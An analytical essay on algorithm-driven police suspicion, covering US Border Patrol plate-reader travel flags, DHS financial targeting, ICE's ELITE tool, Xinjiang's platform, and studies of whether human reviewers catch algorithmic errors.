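Companies have sold this kind of analysis for several years. A Forbes article quoted in beSpacific's *AI Watches Millions Of Cars Daily* described software from Rekor that searched plate databases for suspicious movements. A defendant in a New York drug case had challenged the software. Stanley (2025), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), reported that Flock Safety, a large supplier of plate readers, was beginning to offer something similar. *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over* (Stanley, 2026) described the change as a leap from investigating suspicious vehicles to generating suspicion where none existed.

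### Border Patrol and driving patterns

The US Border Patrol runs the largest known programme of this kind. Tau and Burke (2025) revealed how it works in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, an Associated Press investigation based on interviews with eight former officials and thousands of pages of court and government documents.

The Border Patrol's parent agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), received authority for a domestic plate reader programme in 2017. It hides many of its cameras in traffic barrels and similar equipment, and some are far from any border. CBP can also use readers run by the Drug Enforcement Administration, local police and private companies. One of those companies, Flock, for a time gave it access to at least 1,600 readers in 22 states. Flock told the Associated Press that it had paused its pilot programmes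 with CBP "for now".

The Border Patrol uses these readings to build what it calls "patterns of life". An algorithm flags unusual patterns for a person to inspect, based on a vehicle's origin, destination and route. The agency sets its own criteria, and agents have treated back roads, rental cars and short trips to the border region as suspicious. Tau and Burke could not find out how the algorithm defines an odd route or a quick turnaround.

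If agents decide a flagged car is worth stopping, they may ask local police to stop it. Some of these requests went through a WhatsApp group called Northwest Highway, where Border Patrol agents and Texas deputies exchanged tips about vehicles. One page of the chats shows that a participant had turned on automatic message deletion.

In March 2022 a deputy from Bexar County, Texas, stopped Alek Schott near San Antonio at the Border Patrol's request. Schott had driven from Houston to Carrizo Springs, stayed overnight in a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border, and was driving back after a business meeting. The deputy said Schott had drifted out of his lane. According to Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026), the deputy then asked about drugs and cash, and called for a police dog when Schott refused a search. Video shows the handler gesturing towards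 the dog just before it put its paws on the truck. Officers recorded the dog's action as an alert, searched the truck for about 40 minutes and found nothing.

It isn't certain that an algorithm flagged Schott. Reason reports that AI-powered plate readers flagged his driving, but the court records cited by Tau and Burke describe federal agents observing the trip. The deputy could not have settled the question. He testified that federal agents watch travel patterns through plate scans and other technology, and added, "I just know that they have a lot of toys."

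In February 2025, police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped a delivery driver for doing 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. The Border Patrol had requested the stop and told them the truck could contain contraband. The driver agreed to a search, which turned up none, but the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His employer said the money came from customers who normally paid in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually dropped their attempt to seize the cash and the truck. The employer estimates that the case cost $20,000 in legal fees.

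CBP replied that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under "a stringent, multi-layered policy framework" and federal law. It declined to describe specific operations, citing national security. Its lawyers and staff also told cities and counties in Arizona and Texas to withhold records that the Associated Press had requested.

### How often a driving flag is right

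Nobody outside the government knows how many drivers the programme has led police to stop, or how many of them were carrying anything illegal. One former agent in California said that 85 per cent of his cases turned up contraband once he learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. After finding nothing in Schott's truck, the Texas deputy said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", which would mean a success rate of about 10 per cent. He may have meant all of his unit's searches, including those without a federal tip.

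Suppose a million drivers pass the cameras, 100 of them are smuggling, and the software flags 80 of those 100. Its precision then depends on how many innocent drivers it also flags.

| Innocent drivers flagged | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,400 | 714 | 10% |
| 1 in 71,000 | 14 | 85% |

Sales trips, family visits and deliveries can all look like smuggling routes, so it is hard to believe that software using driving patterns alone would flag only one innocent driver in 71,000. The former agent's 85 per cent is more plausible if he picked a few vehicles from a long list and had other information about them. In that case the figure measures his judgement as well as the software, and doesn't show how well an officer would do by stopping every flagged car.

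CBP could test this by recording the outcome of every stop it requests, including those where police find nothing. These records will be hard to compile later if local police leave the tip out of their reports.

### Homeland Security and financial activity

In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed that the Border Patrol units that use financial data to pick out drivers are called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. The Border Patrol is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). 404 Media identified one team in the Spokane sector, on the Canadian border, and one in the Laredo sector, on the Mexican border. Customs and Border Protection has 20 sectors and would not say whether any others have teams.

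The best-documented case is that of Kyle Olson, who was driving across Montana in May 2026. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* describes how a Border Patrol analyst searched "law enforcement-sensitive databases" and found financial activity that he associated with the drug trade. The analyst also looked at Olson's criminal history, then contacted a Montana Highway Patrol sergeant, who stopped Olson for an obstructed number plate. Officers tested Olson's blood and charged him with driving under the influence. Authorities later charged him with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute.

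The sergeant knew very little about the reason for the tip. According to his own account, quoted in The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*, the analyst had identified a vehicle with "indicators of possible narcotics trafficking". The sergeant could not check that conclusion without the transactions behind it. Olson did have marijuana products in the car, which he was taking home to Wisconsin from his job at a licensed cannabis farm in California. The stop does not show how many other drivers with similar finances had nothing in their cars, though a supporter of the programme could fairly call it a success.

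The DHS document in Olson's case describes a person reviewing databases. A database may have raised an alert first, or the analyst may have started with Olson's name. The document therefore doesn't establish that the case began with an automated flag, even though the team has "predictive" in its name. It also doesn't confirm Techdirt's suspicion that the government runs bank records in bulk through a computer that flags anything unusual.

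CBP told 404 Media that the Border Patrol uses "intelligence-informed analysis" to help identify threats, consistent with law, policy and privacy protections. It refused to discuss its data sources, targeting criteria or methods, arguing that disclosure could compromise investigations and endanger agents and the public. Criminals could change their behaviour if they knew the exact criteria, but that is a weaker reason for CBP's refusal to tell 404 Media whether it gets a warrant. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* adds that the agency will not say how it acquired the records.

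### An officer who showed the driver the map

Drivers rarely learn about the data that led to a stop. Grace Knowles, whose account Stanley published in October 2026, was an exception. In September 2025 she was driving from New Orleans to Florida on a long road trip when an officer pulled her over, supposedly for staying in the left lane too long. He asked for proof that she had been in New Orleans, and she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. He then told her that he worked for the FBI and that a scan of her plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns".

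The officer invited her into his car and showed her a map of the United States with circles where cameras had recorded her. Clicking on a circle opened a photograph of her number plate. He had thought she was lying about New Orleans because the system had no record of her there. The cameras had presumably missed her, but he treated the missing record as evidence against her until she produced the pamphlet.

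Stanley concludes that a surveillance system had flagged Knowles's travel as suspicious. But the officer's words, as Knowles remembers them, could also mean that he scanned her plate, looked at the map and made that judgement himself. Her account does not identify the software, and Stanley says only that the stop may have been part of the Border Patrol programme.

The other stops Stanley collected vary in how much automation they involved. Border officers questioned a Californian grandmother about the time she spent at casinos, apparently because of where she had driven. In April 2025, police targeted a man for travelling between Wisconsin and Michigan, where marijuana is legal. An officer could have noticed either pattern by searching a plate database by hand. These cases show that police use travel records to choose whom to stop, but not how often software makes the first selection.

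Flock's newer tools could make that distinction harder to draw. According to files that Stanley says Wired obtained, some police already use a Flock system that lets them ask an AI open-ended questions about plate readings, arrest records, case files and data from commercial brokers. An officer could start a search by asking for cars that behave like those of drug couriers, and the software would then determine what counts as such behaviour.

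In the Newsweek article *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*, Greenwood (2026) points out that plate readers also have legitimate uses, such as finding stolen cars. Stanley's criticism would not apply to a plate reader used only for that.

### Parallel construction

In these cases the officer gave the driver a different reason for the stop. Border Patrol agents and local police call these "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops, the last because a wall separates the tip from the official explanation. The stated reason may be true, as it apparently was for the delivery driver in Kingsville. Traffic law has so many rules that an officer who follows a car long enough will usually find one the driver has broken.

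In parallel construction, investigators who receive information from a secret source build a second trail of evidence and present it as the origin of the case. Gizmodo traces public awareness of the practice to a 2013 Reuters investigation. Reuters found that a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration passed on intelligence, some of it from the National Security Agency, and told agents to "recreate" the trail of evidence without it.

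A plate flag can disappear from the record in the same way. An analyst tells a deputy about a car, the deputy stops it after seeing it drift across a line, and a dog alerts, but the report begins with the drifting. The deputy who stopped Schott testified that he usually writes "subsequent to prior knowledge" in such reports, which indicates that there was a tip without naming its source. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details of its hidden plate readers.

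A judge who reads such a report can decide whether the driver crossed the line, but will not think to ask how accurate the flag was. The defence cannot challenge an algorithm it doesn't know about. The agency also never learns from a court that a pattern was a poor reason for suspicion.

The known cases came to light because the concealment failed. Prosecutors gave Olson the DHS document as part of his court case. Schott's dashboard camera showed that he had not drifted, and his lawyers recovered some of the messages that the deputy had deleted. People who leave a stop without charges have no court case in which to ask for documents, so innocent drivers are the least likely to learn that they were flagged.

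On 28 September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County liable in Schott's case. The verdict centred on evidence that the stated violation never happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom (Putman, 2026). The jury therefore did not have to decide whether an unusual trip is a good enough reason to stop someone. If Schott had crossed the line as alleged, or had not owned a camera, he might well have lost.

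### ELITE and the choice of where to raid

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a tool that helps officers decide where to look for people to deport. Palantir, a data analysis company, developed the tool, which is called Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE). *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes how ELITE combines government and commercial data into files on potential targets, shows their likely locations on a map and gives each an "Address Confidence" score.

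ELITE's score estimates whether a person can be found at an address. It does not forecast crime, so ELITE is closely related to predictive policing but not an example of it. But like a crime map, it sends officers to a place, where they will also meet people who are not on the list.

In October 2025, immigration officers waited in unmarked cars outside an apartment complex in Woodburn, Oregon, then broke the window of a van and pulled out a 45-year-old woman. Her lawyers say officers arrested her and more than 30 others in a dragnet. Each team had a goal of eight arrests a day, which gave officers a reason to prefer places where the map showed many possible targets.

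That December, a deportation officer testified that the raid was based on a lead from ELITE, which he compared to Google Maps. It showed officers how many people were living in an area and how likely they were to be there. He did not know what data or evidence its recommendations were based on.

Suppose ten people on the list are linked to one apartment complex, and each has a score that means a 50 per cent chance of being there. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them is there is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent, so the complex looks like an excellent place to go. But an officer can't tell from these numbers whether a particular person leaving it is one of the ten, so the map can be accurate about the building and still give no reason to detain that person.

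An officer also needs to know where an address came from to judge how far to trust it. A lease signed last month and a five-year-old delivery record could both contribute to a score, but only the lease is good evidence that someone lives there now. The officer in Oregon could not have told which kind of record his address came from. ELITE did not order the raid, so it was formally decision support, but the officer had no independent grounds for preferring one address to another.

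### The argument about synthetic suspicion

Laperruque uses the term "synthetic suspicion" for cases in which AI creates the justification for a police action. The fear is that this suspicion will replace evidence, investigation and human review. Once a flag counts as a reason to act, police no longer need to observe anything suspicious themselves, and no one may ever ask what the flag was based on.

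This describes ELITE better than the Border Patrol's driving programme. Laperruque writes that the system designates vehicles as suspicious and flags them to be pulled over, but Tau and Burke describe a person inspecting the flagged patterns before a stop. Some of Laperruque's most serious examples come from facial recognition, which identifies people rather than predicting what they will do. A birth certificate or an alibi should correct a wrong match, because the mistake is factual. A driver with an unusual route has no comparable document to prove that the trip was innocent, although a museum pamphlet seems to have been enough for Knowles.

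A former Border Patrol official in effect defended the programme by comparing it to what agents had always done. He said they learned from experience which vehicles and routes smugglers might use, found a legal ground such as speeding, and pulled drivers over for questioning. On this view, the software only makes an old practice more systematic, and might be fairer than an agent's hunch about who looks like a smuggler.

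Police used pretexts to stop cars long before plate readers existed, but automated flags differ from an agent's hunch in two ways. First, an agent at the roadside can have hunches only about passing cars, whereas the plate-reader network covers millions of drivers. Second, an agent who acts on a hunch has seen the car and can answer questions in court about what seemed wrong. When an analyst phones in a tip, the deputy who testifies may know nothing about its basis. Nobody can tell whether the software is fairer than a hunch while its criteria are secret.

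### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

Police in Xinjiang, in north-west China, have used flags on a far larger scale against Uyghurs and other Muslims. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes their system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch wrote the report after taking apart a copy of the mobile app that officials used with the platform. The platform combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and alerts officials to mostly legal behaviour, such as using an unusual amount of electricity or driving a car registered to someone else.

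An official who receives an electricity alert has to investigate and enter a reason in the app, such as that the household bought new appliances. The official can also mark the case for further investigation by police. The app scores officials on how well they complete their tasks, so those who do little with their alerts risk trouble with their superiors.

According to the China Cables, leaked government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in the week of 19 to 25 June 2017. Authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention, together 67 per cent of those flagged. The rest were not necessarily cleared, since officials may not have found them yet. The Chinese embassy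 in London called the documents a fabrication.

This evidence is too old to show how the platform works in 2026. In December 2020 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, many of whom the platform had flagged. But the list covers only detentions from mid-2016 to late 2018.

Officials in Xinjiang investigated individual flags more thoroughly than the Texas deputy did. They visited homes, asked questions and recorded answers. These checks did not protect people, because the authorities treated lawful behaviour as grounds for detention. A careful official could confirm that someone had called a relative abroad, and the call would then count against that person. Reviewing a flag helps only if the reviewer is allowed to decide that the flagged behaviour is no reason to act.

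### Whether the officer has reviewed the flag

An officer asked to make a stop can decline the request, let the driver go after a warning, or search the car. But to review the flag, the officer would have to see the information behind it before the stop and be free to reject it. The deputy in Texas and the sergeant in Montana seem to have had that freedom but not the information. The officer who stopped Knowles had a map of her travels, but he compared it with her story only after pulling her over.

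A roadside search tests whether the suspicion was correct, but it burdens the driver. Schott lost more than an hour, and the delivery driver was arrested although the search found no contraband. If the search counted as human review, every wrong flag would look like evidence that the safeguard had worked.

Any real review happens earlier, when a federal analyst decides which flags to pass on. The analyst may pass on a doubtful flag because they expect the officer to check it properly, while the officer assumes the analyst already has, so neither checks it. CBP's policies may prevent this, but the agency has not published enough about them for outsiders to tell.

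Analysts could include with each request the trips or transactions that triggered the tip, how often similar tips had led to contraband, and the innocent explanations they had ruled out. An officer who read that Schott was flagged because of one overnight trip with a hotel stay and a business meeting would have had a good reason to let him drive on.

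## Whether human review catches errors

Human review makes flags more accurate only if reviewers reject wrong flags more often than right ones. Let p be the share of flags that are right. If reviewers accept a share a of the right flags and a share b of the wrong ones, the precision of the flags that get through is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose software raises 1,000 flags and four teams review them. If p is 10 per cent, 100 flags are right and 900 are wrong.

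| Team | Right flags accepted | Wrong flags accepted | Override rate | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 of 100 | 855 of 900 | 5% | 10% |
| B | 90 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 55% | 20% |
| C | 45 of 100 | 405 of 900 | 55% | 10% |
| D | 27 of 100 | 423 of 900 | 55% | 6% |

Team A accepts 95 per cent of both right and wrong flags, so precision stays at 10 per cent. Team B accepts 90 per cent of the right flags and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, which doubles precision. Teams C and D each reject 550 flags, the same number as Team B. Team C cannot tell right flags from wrong ones, so it does no better than rejecting flags at random, and Team D's choices lower precision.

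An override rate alone therefore cannot show whether review works, and neither can VioGén's 95 per cent acceptance rate. The ratio a/b is more informative. Before review, the odds that a flag is right are 1 to 9. For accepted flags, review multiplies these odds by a/b. Team B's ratio is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, which raises the odds to 1 to 4. For an accepted flag to be as likely right as wrong, the ratio would have to be 9, for example if reviewers accepted 90 per cent of the right flags and 10 per cent of the wrong ones.

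Team B is more precise, but it also rejects ten correct flags. Compared with acting on every flag, its review spares 540 people a mistaken police action, or 54 for each correct flag it rejects. That trade-off may be worthwhile if a wrong flag means searching an innocent driver's car and a correct one finds a small quantity of drugs, but it is a bad one if a wrong flag leads only to an extra phone call and a correct one identifies a woman whose partner is about to attack her.

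Police forces seldom have the data to calculate a and b, because they follow up the flags they accept but usually don't find out whether a rejected flag was right. A force could check a random sample of rejected flags. This is reasonable if checking means calling a possible victim, but hard to justify if it means stopping a car that an officer has just decided to let go.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

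*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that people keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None requires an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to test whether its staff can oversee it. Green argues that most people cannot do the oversight these policies call for, and that the promise of human review makes flawed tools look acceptable.

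Research on automation bias supports the claim about people's ability. Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the system raised no alert, from errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. Experts make both kinds, and training reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. People also reject good advice. According to Green, studies repeatedly find that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but that people are typically wrong about when to depart from it. In the formula, this means a is too close to b, or even below it.

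Much of this evidence comes from outside policing. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, which raised detention rates. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score. Telling these judges to trust the software less would not have helped, because they were already often overriding it.

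Errors may be hard to catch partly because agencies adopt an algorithm expecting it to predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. This is plausible when reviewers have the same information as the software, but less so when they have information it lacks, as the Swiss officer who dismissed a burglary alert did.

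Green's police examples concern facial recognition, not forecasting. In London, officers using a live system judged its matches correct three times as often as the matches actually were. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a match that was clearly wrong. The police chief later said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed a poor investigation. The companies behind the system also blamed the people who used it, and the force disciplined a detective and a commanding officer.

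The detective could have investigated more carefully, but the same police chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time and had chosen to use it. Green therefore holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers. Human oversight lets agencies credit the algorithm for successes and blame the nearest employee for failures.

A court ruling also shows how review can lend legitimacy to a tool. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score that doesn't change any sentences can't improve them.

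### Child welfare staff who noticed miscalculated scores

The strongest evidence that reviewers can catch mistakes also comes from outside policing. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child welfare hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced software that shows them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child will have to leave home reaches 18, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". Workers need a supervisor's approval to close such a case without an investigation.

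Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. It would have been unethical to cause these errors deliberately in an experiment with real children. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 referrals.

Call workers sent for investigation 66 per cent of the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those mislabelled as mandatory. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation almost 60 per cent of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. Social workers who visited the families then offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases and in 15 per cent of the rest, so the call workers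 had probably recognised real need.

These results suggest that people take a score into account but don't simply obey it. Workers closed a third of the mandatory cases, even though each closure required a supervisor's approval. Cases that deserved the mandatory label went to investigation 71 per cent of the time after the software arrived, up from 58 per cent before.

The workers were still far from reliable at spotting false alarms. They accepted 57 per cent of the wrong mandatory labels (b) and 66 per cent of all mandatory labels, so the rate for correct labels (a) was somewhat above 66 per cent. Even if a was 75 per cent, reviewers with the same skill would raise the precision of the 1,000 police flags only from 10 to about 13 per cent.

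A "wrong" score in this study is also one that the software miscalculated, not a forecast that turned out to be false. The fault affected facts that workers could still read correctly in the county's records, so a careful worker could see that the score didn't fit the case. A correctly calculated score can be wrong about a family too, and the records may not reveal it. The study doesn't show whether workers can recognise such cases.

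De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the records was a major reason for the workers' success. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed, and people who start the job later may not develop the same skill. Police who stop a car on a federal analyst's tip often have neither advantage.

Reviewers may also make different mistakes depending on the task. Most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, for example by pilots or doctors, where a correct answer already exists. In forecasting, researchers more often find algorithm aversion, in which people stop using a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if it predicts better than they do. Police experience seems to fit this pattern. London officers trusted facial matches, a form of diagnosis, too much, while many Philadelphia officers dismissed crime forecasts after seeing a few misses. Two cities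 are too few to establish a rule, but training police staff only to resist automation bias may not address the mistake they are more likely to make with forecasts.

### Dutch officers and advice that matches their instincts

Officers may also judge advice by whether it agrees with them. *'Just like I thought'*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, tested this in a 2021 online survey of 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. They had to help close off the area, and a mock AI system recommended one of two places on a map where the suspects might pass. The researchers modelled the mock system on one that the Dutch police were developing.

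Interviews with other officers had shown which place most would choose by instinct. After the robbery, for example, they expected the suspects to drive to the motorway. The software randomly recommended either the expected place or the other one, and gave a brief explanation in some cases. Officers rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings from 294 completed scenarios.

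| Advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Against the officers' instinct | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with the officers' instinct | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted advice more when it matched their instinct (p = 0.003). Explanations had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.33). Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28 per cent higher odds of following the advice.

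Selten and colleagues found that officers trusted recommendations more when they confirmed what the officers already thought. Their statement that officers only trust such recommendations is too strong, because the gap was less than half a point and even unexpected advice scored well above 4, the midpoint of the scale. The suspects were also fictional and could have taken either route, so there was no right answer. The experiment therefore shows that officers agree selectively, but not whether they would have noticed a mistake.

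Selective agreement helps if the officers' instincts are good. An officer who knows that robbers use the motorway will reject a poor recommendation to watch a footpath. Selective agreement does harm if the software's predictions reflect the officers' own false beliefs, which is likely when the software was trained on records those officers wrote.

In an earlier experiment cited by Selten and colleagues, on schools rather than policing, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. But whatever the source, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This ethnic pattern did not appear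 when the researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, possibly because a recent national scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm had made them unusually alert to discrimination.

Such a bias could escape notice. Suppose that, among the 1,000 flags, half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones concern people who fit a stereotype. Reviewers accept 80 per cent of the flags about these people and 20 per cent of the others, whether or not the flag is right. They accept 50 right flags and 450 wrong ones, so precision is still 10 per cent. But people who fit the stereotype now make up 80 per cent of those wrongly flagged, up from 50 per cent before the review. An auditor who looked only at precision would conclude that the review had made no difference.

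### Explanations can raise trust without improving decisions

Reviewers who can't tell right advice from wrong might do better if they could see how the software reached its result. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested this idea with a mock predictive policing system. Their participants were 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people with no police background.

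In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and chose a hotspot for a patrol. They then saw the software's choice and made a final decision, with three minutes for the task. Some saw only this choice. Others also saw an explanation in text, graphics or both. The explanation gave a confidence score, a similar past case and the factors behind the prediction, with a percentage for each factor.

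Retired officers who saw text and graphics together reported more trust in the software, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other formats. But the 12 officers were divided among four formats, about three in each, and the researchers report no significance test for the difference. Among the 180 lay participants, the format had no significant effect on trust, although they rated explanations with graphics as more useful than no explanation.

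None of the explanations helped participants make better use of the software's advice. On average, officers' final choice of hotspot was correct in four of the eight rounds, and lay participants' in three. The software was correct in four rounds and the investigation notes in five, so officers did no better on average than if they had always followed the software, and both groups would have done better by always following the notes.

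The low scores are weaker evidence about how well people catch errors. Mehrotra and colleagues decided in advance which hotspot counted as correct, and in one round both the notes and the software pointed to the wrong place, so participants had little chance of getting it right. The comparison between formats is fairer because everyone faced the same rounds.

Participants' comments suggest why the explanations had so little effect. Half of the officers wrote that they reasoned for themselves before looking at the software's recommendation, which fits the selective agreement in the experiment with serving officers. Twelve lay participants reported that they just followed the software when an explanation was hard to understand, because checking it was too much work, so explanations meant to encourage scrutiny had the opposite effect on them.

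Other experiments, mostly outside policing, have produced similar results. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and one in which people were worse at detecting a model's errors when they could see how it worked. But Selten and colleagues mention earlier research in which explanations helped people spot an algorithm's mistakes.

An explanation describes how the software reached its result, and even a false result can have a clear explanation. The Allegheny County workers received no explanation of their scores but could read the case records. If the software flags a vehicle, a message that "route pattern" contributed 62 per cent to the result explains the flag, but an officer can find out that the flag is wrong from evidence such as a record of why the driver made the trip. A police force that can afford only one should probably give reviewers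 the evidence.

Green also sees promise in Agudo's proposal that people decide before they see the software's advice. The supporting experiments come from outside policing. In the hotspot experiment, everyone made a first choice before seeing the software's, and the results were still poor, so deciding first doesn't guarantee a good final choice. The experiment can't show whether this step helped, because nobody skipped it.

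### Officers who accepted the first crime map

A review can also fail because the reviewer never looks at an alternative. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (Haque, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2019 study in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, in which 60 people used an interactive crime map to look for hotspots. The participants were 39 residents, 14 technical experts and seven people from law enforcement.

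The map used kernel density estimation, a common method that spreads each recorded crime over the area around it and adds up the results. Users choose how far to spread each crime by setting the bandwidth. A large bandwidth merges separate clusters into one broad hotspot, while a small one can turn a few crimes on a single street into a hotspot. The same robberies, thefts and stolen cars can therefore produce quite different maps, and no single map is the correct one.

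Law enforcement participants often accepted the first map they saw, while residents and technical experts were more inclined to change settings and compare results. Haque and colleagues call this anchoring bias, the tendency to rely too much on the first piece of information. Similarly, officers in Philadelphia who distrusted forecasts accepted the department's ordinary crime maps.

A more favourable explanation is that a rough map may have been enough for the police participants because they planned to rely on local knowledge anyway. They paid more attention to landmarks, district boundaries and links between crimes than to the exact hotspots. Adjusting the settings also doesn't prove better judgement, since a resident could try ten maps and choose the worst. The study included only seven people from law enforcement, so it can't settle the matter, but it suggests that whoever chooses the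 default settings greatly influences which streets officers regard as dangerous.

### Green's proposal for institutional oversight

Green proposes moving the main check from the employee who sees each result to the institution that decides whether to use the tool. An agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing and then obtain public approval before using it. Green does not want algorithms to decide alone.

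The written justification starts with uses that no safeguard can make acceptable. Green puts predictive policing and facial recognition in this category and argues that governments should ban both. A more accurate system or a more careful reviewer would not remove the objection, which is to the surveillance and injustice that remain when the software works as intended. The rest of the proposal therefore matters for predictive policing mainly in places that reject a ban.

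For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests for the task, and outsiders can inspect its code, data and development. The standard is higher when an error could cause more harm.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm involved only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
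| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides mostly or entirely alone | People decide, with the algorithm involved only where research shows a benefit |

An agency that wants people and software to work together must show that the combination improves decisions. Until it does, the default assumption would be that human oversight does not work. Researchers would first run quick laboratory experiments with members of the public, then test the people who will use the tool at work. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring its staff, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

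The agency would then publish its report for a democratic decision. For a city police department, Green suggests a procedure like the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to report on a surveillance technology's purpose, effects and rules. The city council discusses the report in public before it approves or rejects the technology. State and federal agencies could publish a proposal, invite comments and answer them.

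If this procedure were applied to the Alder Street map, the police department would have to show that sergeants keep good squares more often than bad ones, and that patrols based on the reviewed map work better than patrols based on the sergeants' own choice. It would no longer be enough to say that a sergeant reviews the twenty squares every morning.

### Objections to the proposal

Such proof would require reviewing many flags. Suppose sergeants or analysts, like the Allegheny County staff, accept 66 per cent of right flags and 57 per cent of wrong ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 450 flags of each kind. If only one flag in ten is right, reviewers would have to check about 4,500 real flags to reach 450 right ones. A large city could manage this, but a department with one analyst probably could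 not. Small departments could share a test, although the result might not apply to a station with different staff or a heavier workload.

Laboratory tests would need fewer flags because researchers can choose how many are correct. But people may behave differently when nobody's safety is at stake. De-Arteaga and colleagues make this point about child welfare, where the most useful evidence came from a fault in a system already in use. A police department relying on a laboratory test could therefore reject a tool that staff would use well, or approve one that they would stop checking on a busy night. Monitoring after adoption would catch some of these mistakes, but only after the tool had affected people.

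The proposal may also hold algorithms to a stricter standard than people. A force must stop using software if it cannot prove the software's value, but a sergeant can send cars wherever crime seems likely without any proof. In Kent and Los Angeles, more crimes occurred in the boxes the algorithm chose than in those analysts chose, so rejecting software could leave a force with a less accurate method. Green answers that an agency without an algorithm can pursue other reforms instead of keeping its old practice. That is true, but the council should then ask for evidence about those reforms too.

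Green's pessimism about reviewers is also open to challenge. The Allegheny County study shows that trained staff with access to records can correct some errors, and the few experiments with police have measured trust more often than success in catching mistakes. Both points are reasons to test particular review arrangements before giving up on them, but an agency that wants to rely on review would still have to show that it works.

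Public approval also has limits. Green acknowledges that getting people to take part in such decisions remains difficult. A council majority could also approve a patrol map whose mistakes fall mainly on a few neighbourhoods with little influence at city hall, and the vote would give the map more legitimacy than a sergeant's review did. Those mistakes would be harder to overlook if the council asked the police for acceptance rates and wrong flags by neighbourhood before voting.

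## What the law requires of human involvement

Green wants agencies to prove that human review works before they rely on it, but most law on automated decisions requires less. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, much depends on whether a human took a real part in the decision about a person. Other rules restrict what a prediction may rest on, what a reviewer must be able to do, or how police may search their own records. The main limit in the United States, which is decades older than the software, is that an officer needs a reason to suspect the particular person they stop.

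### When a decision counts as "solely" automated

Police forces in the EU work under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), known as the Law Enforcement Directive. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A member state can authorise such decisions by law, but the law must give people safeguards, at minimum the right to have a human intervene.

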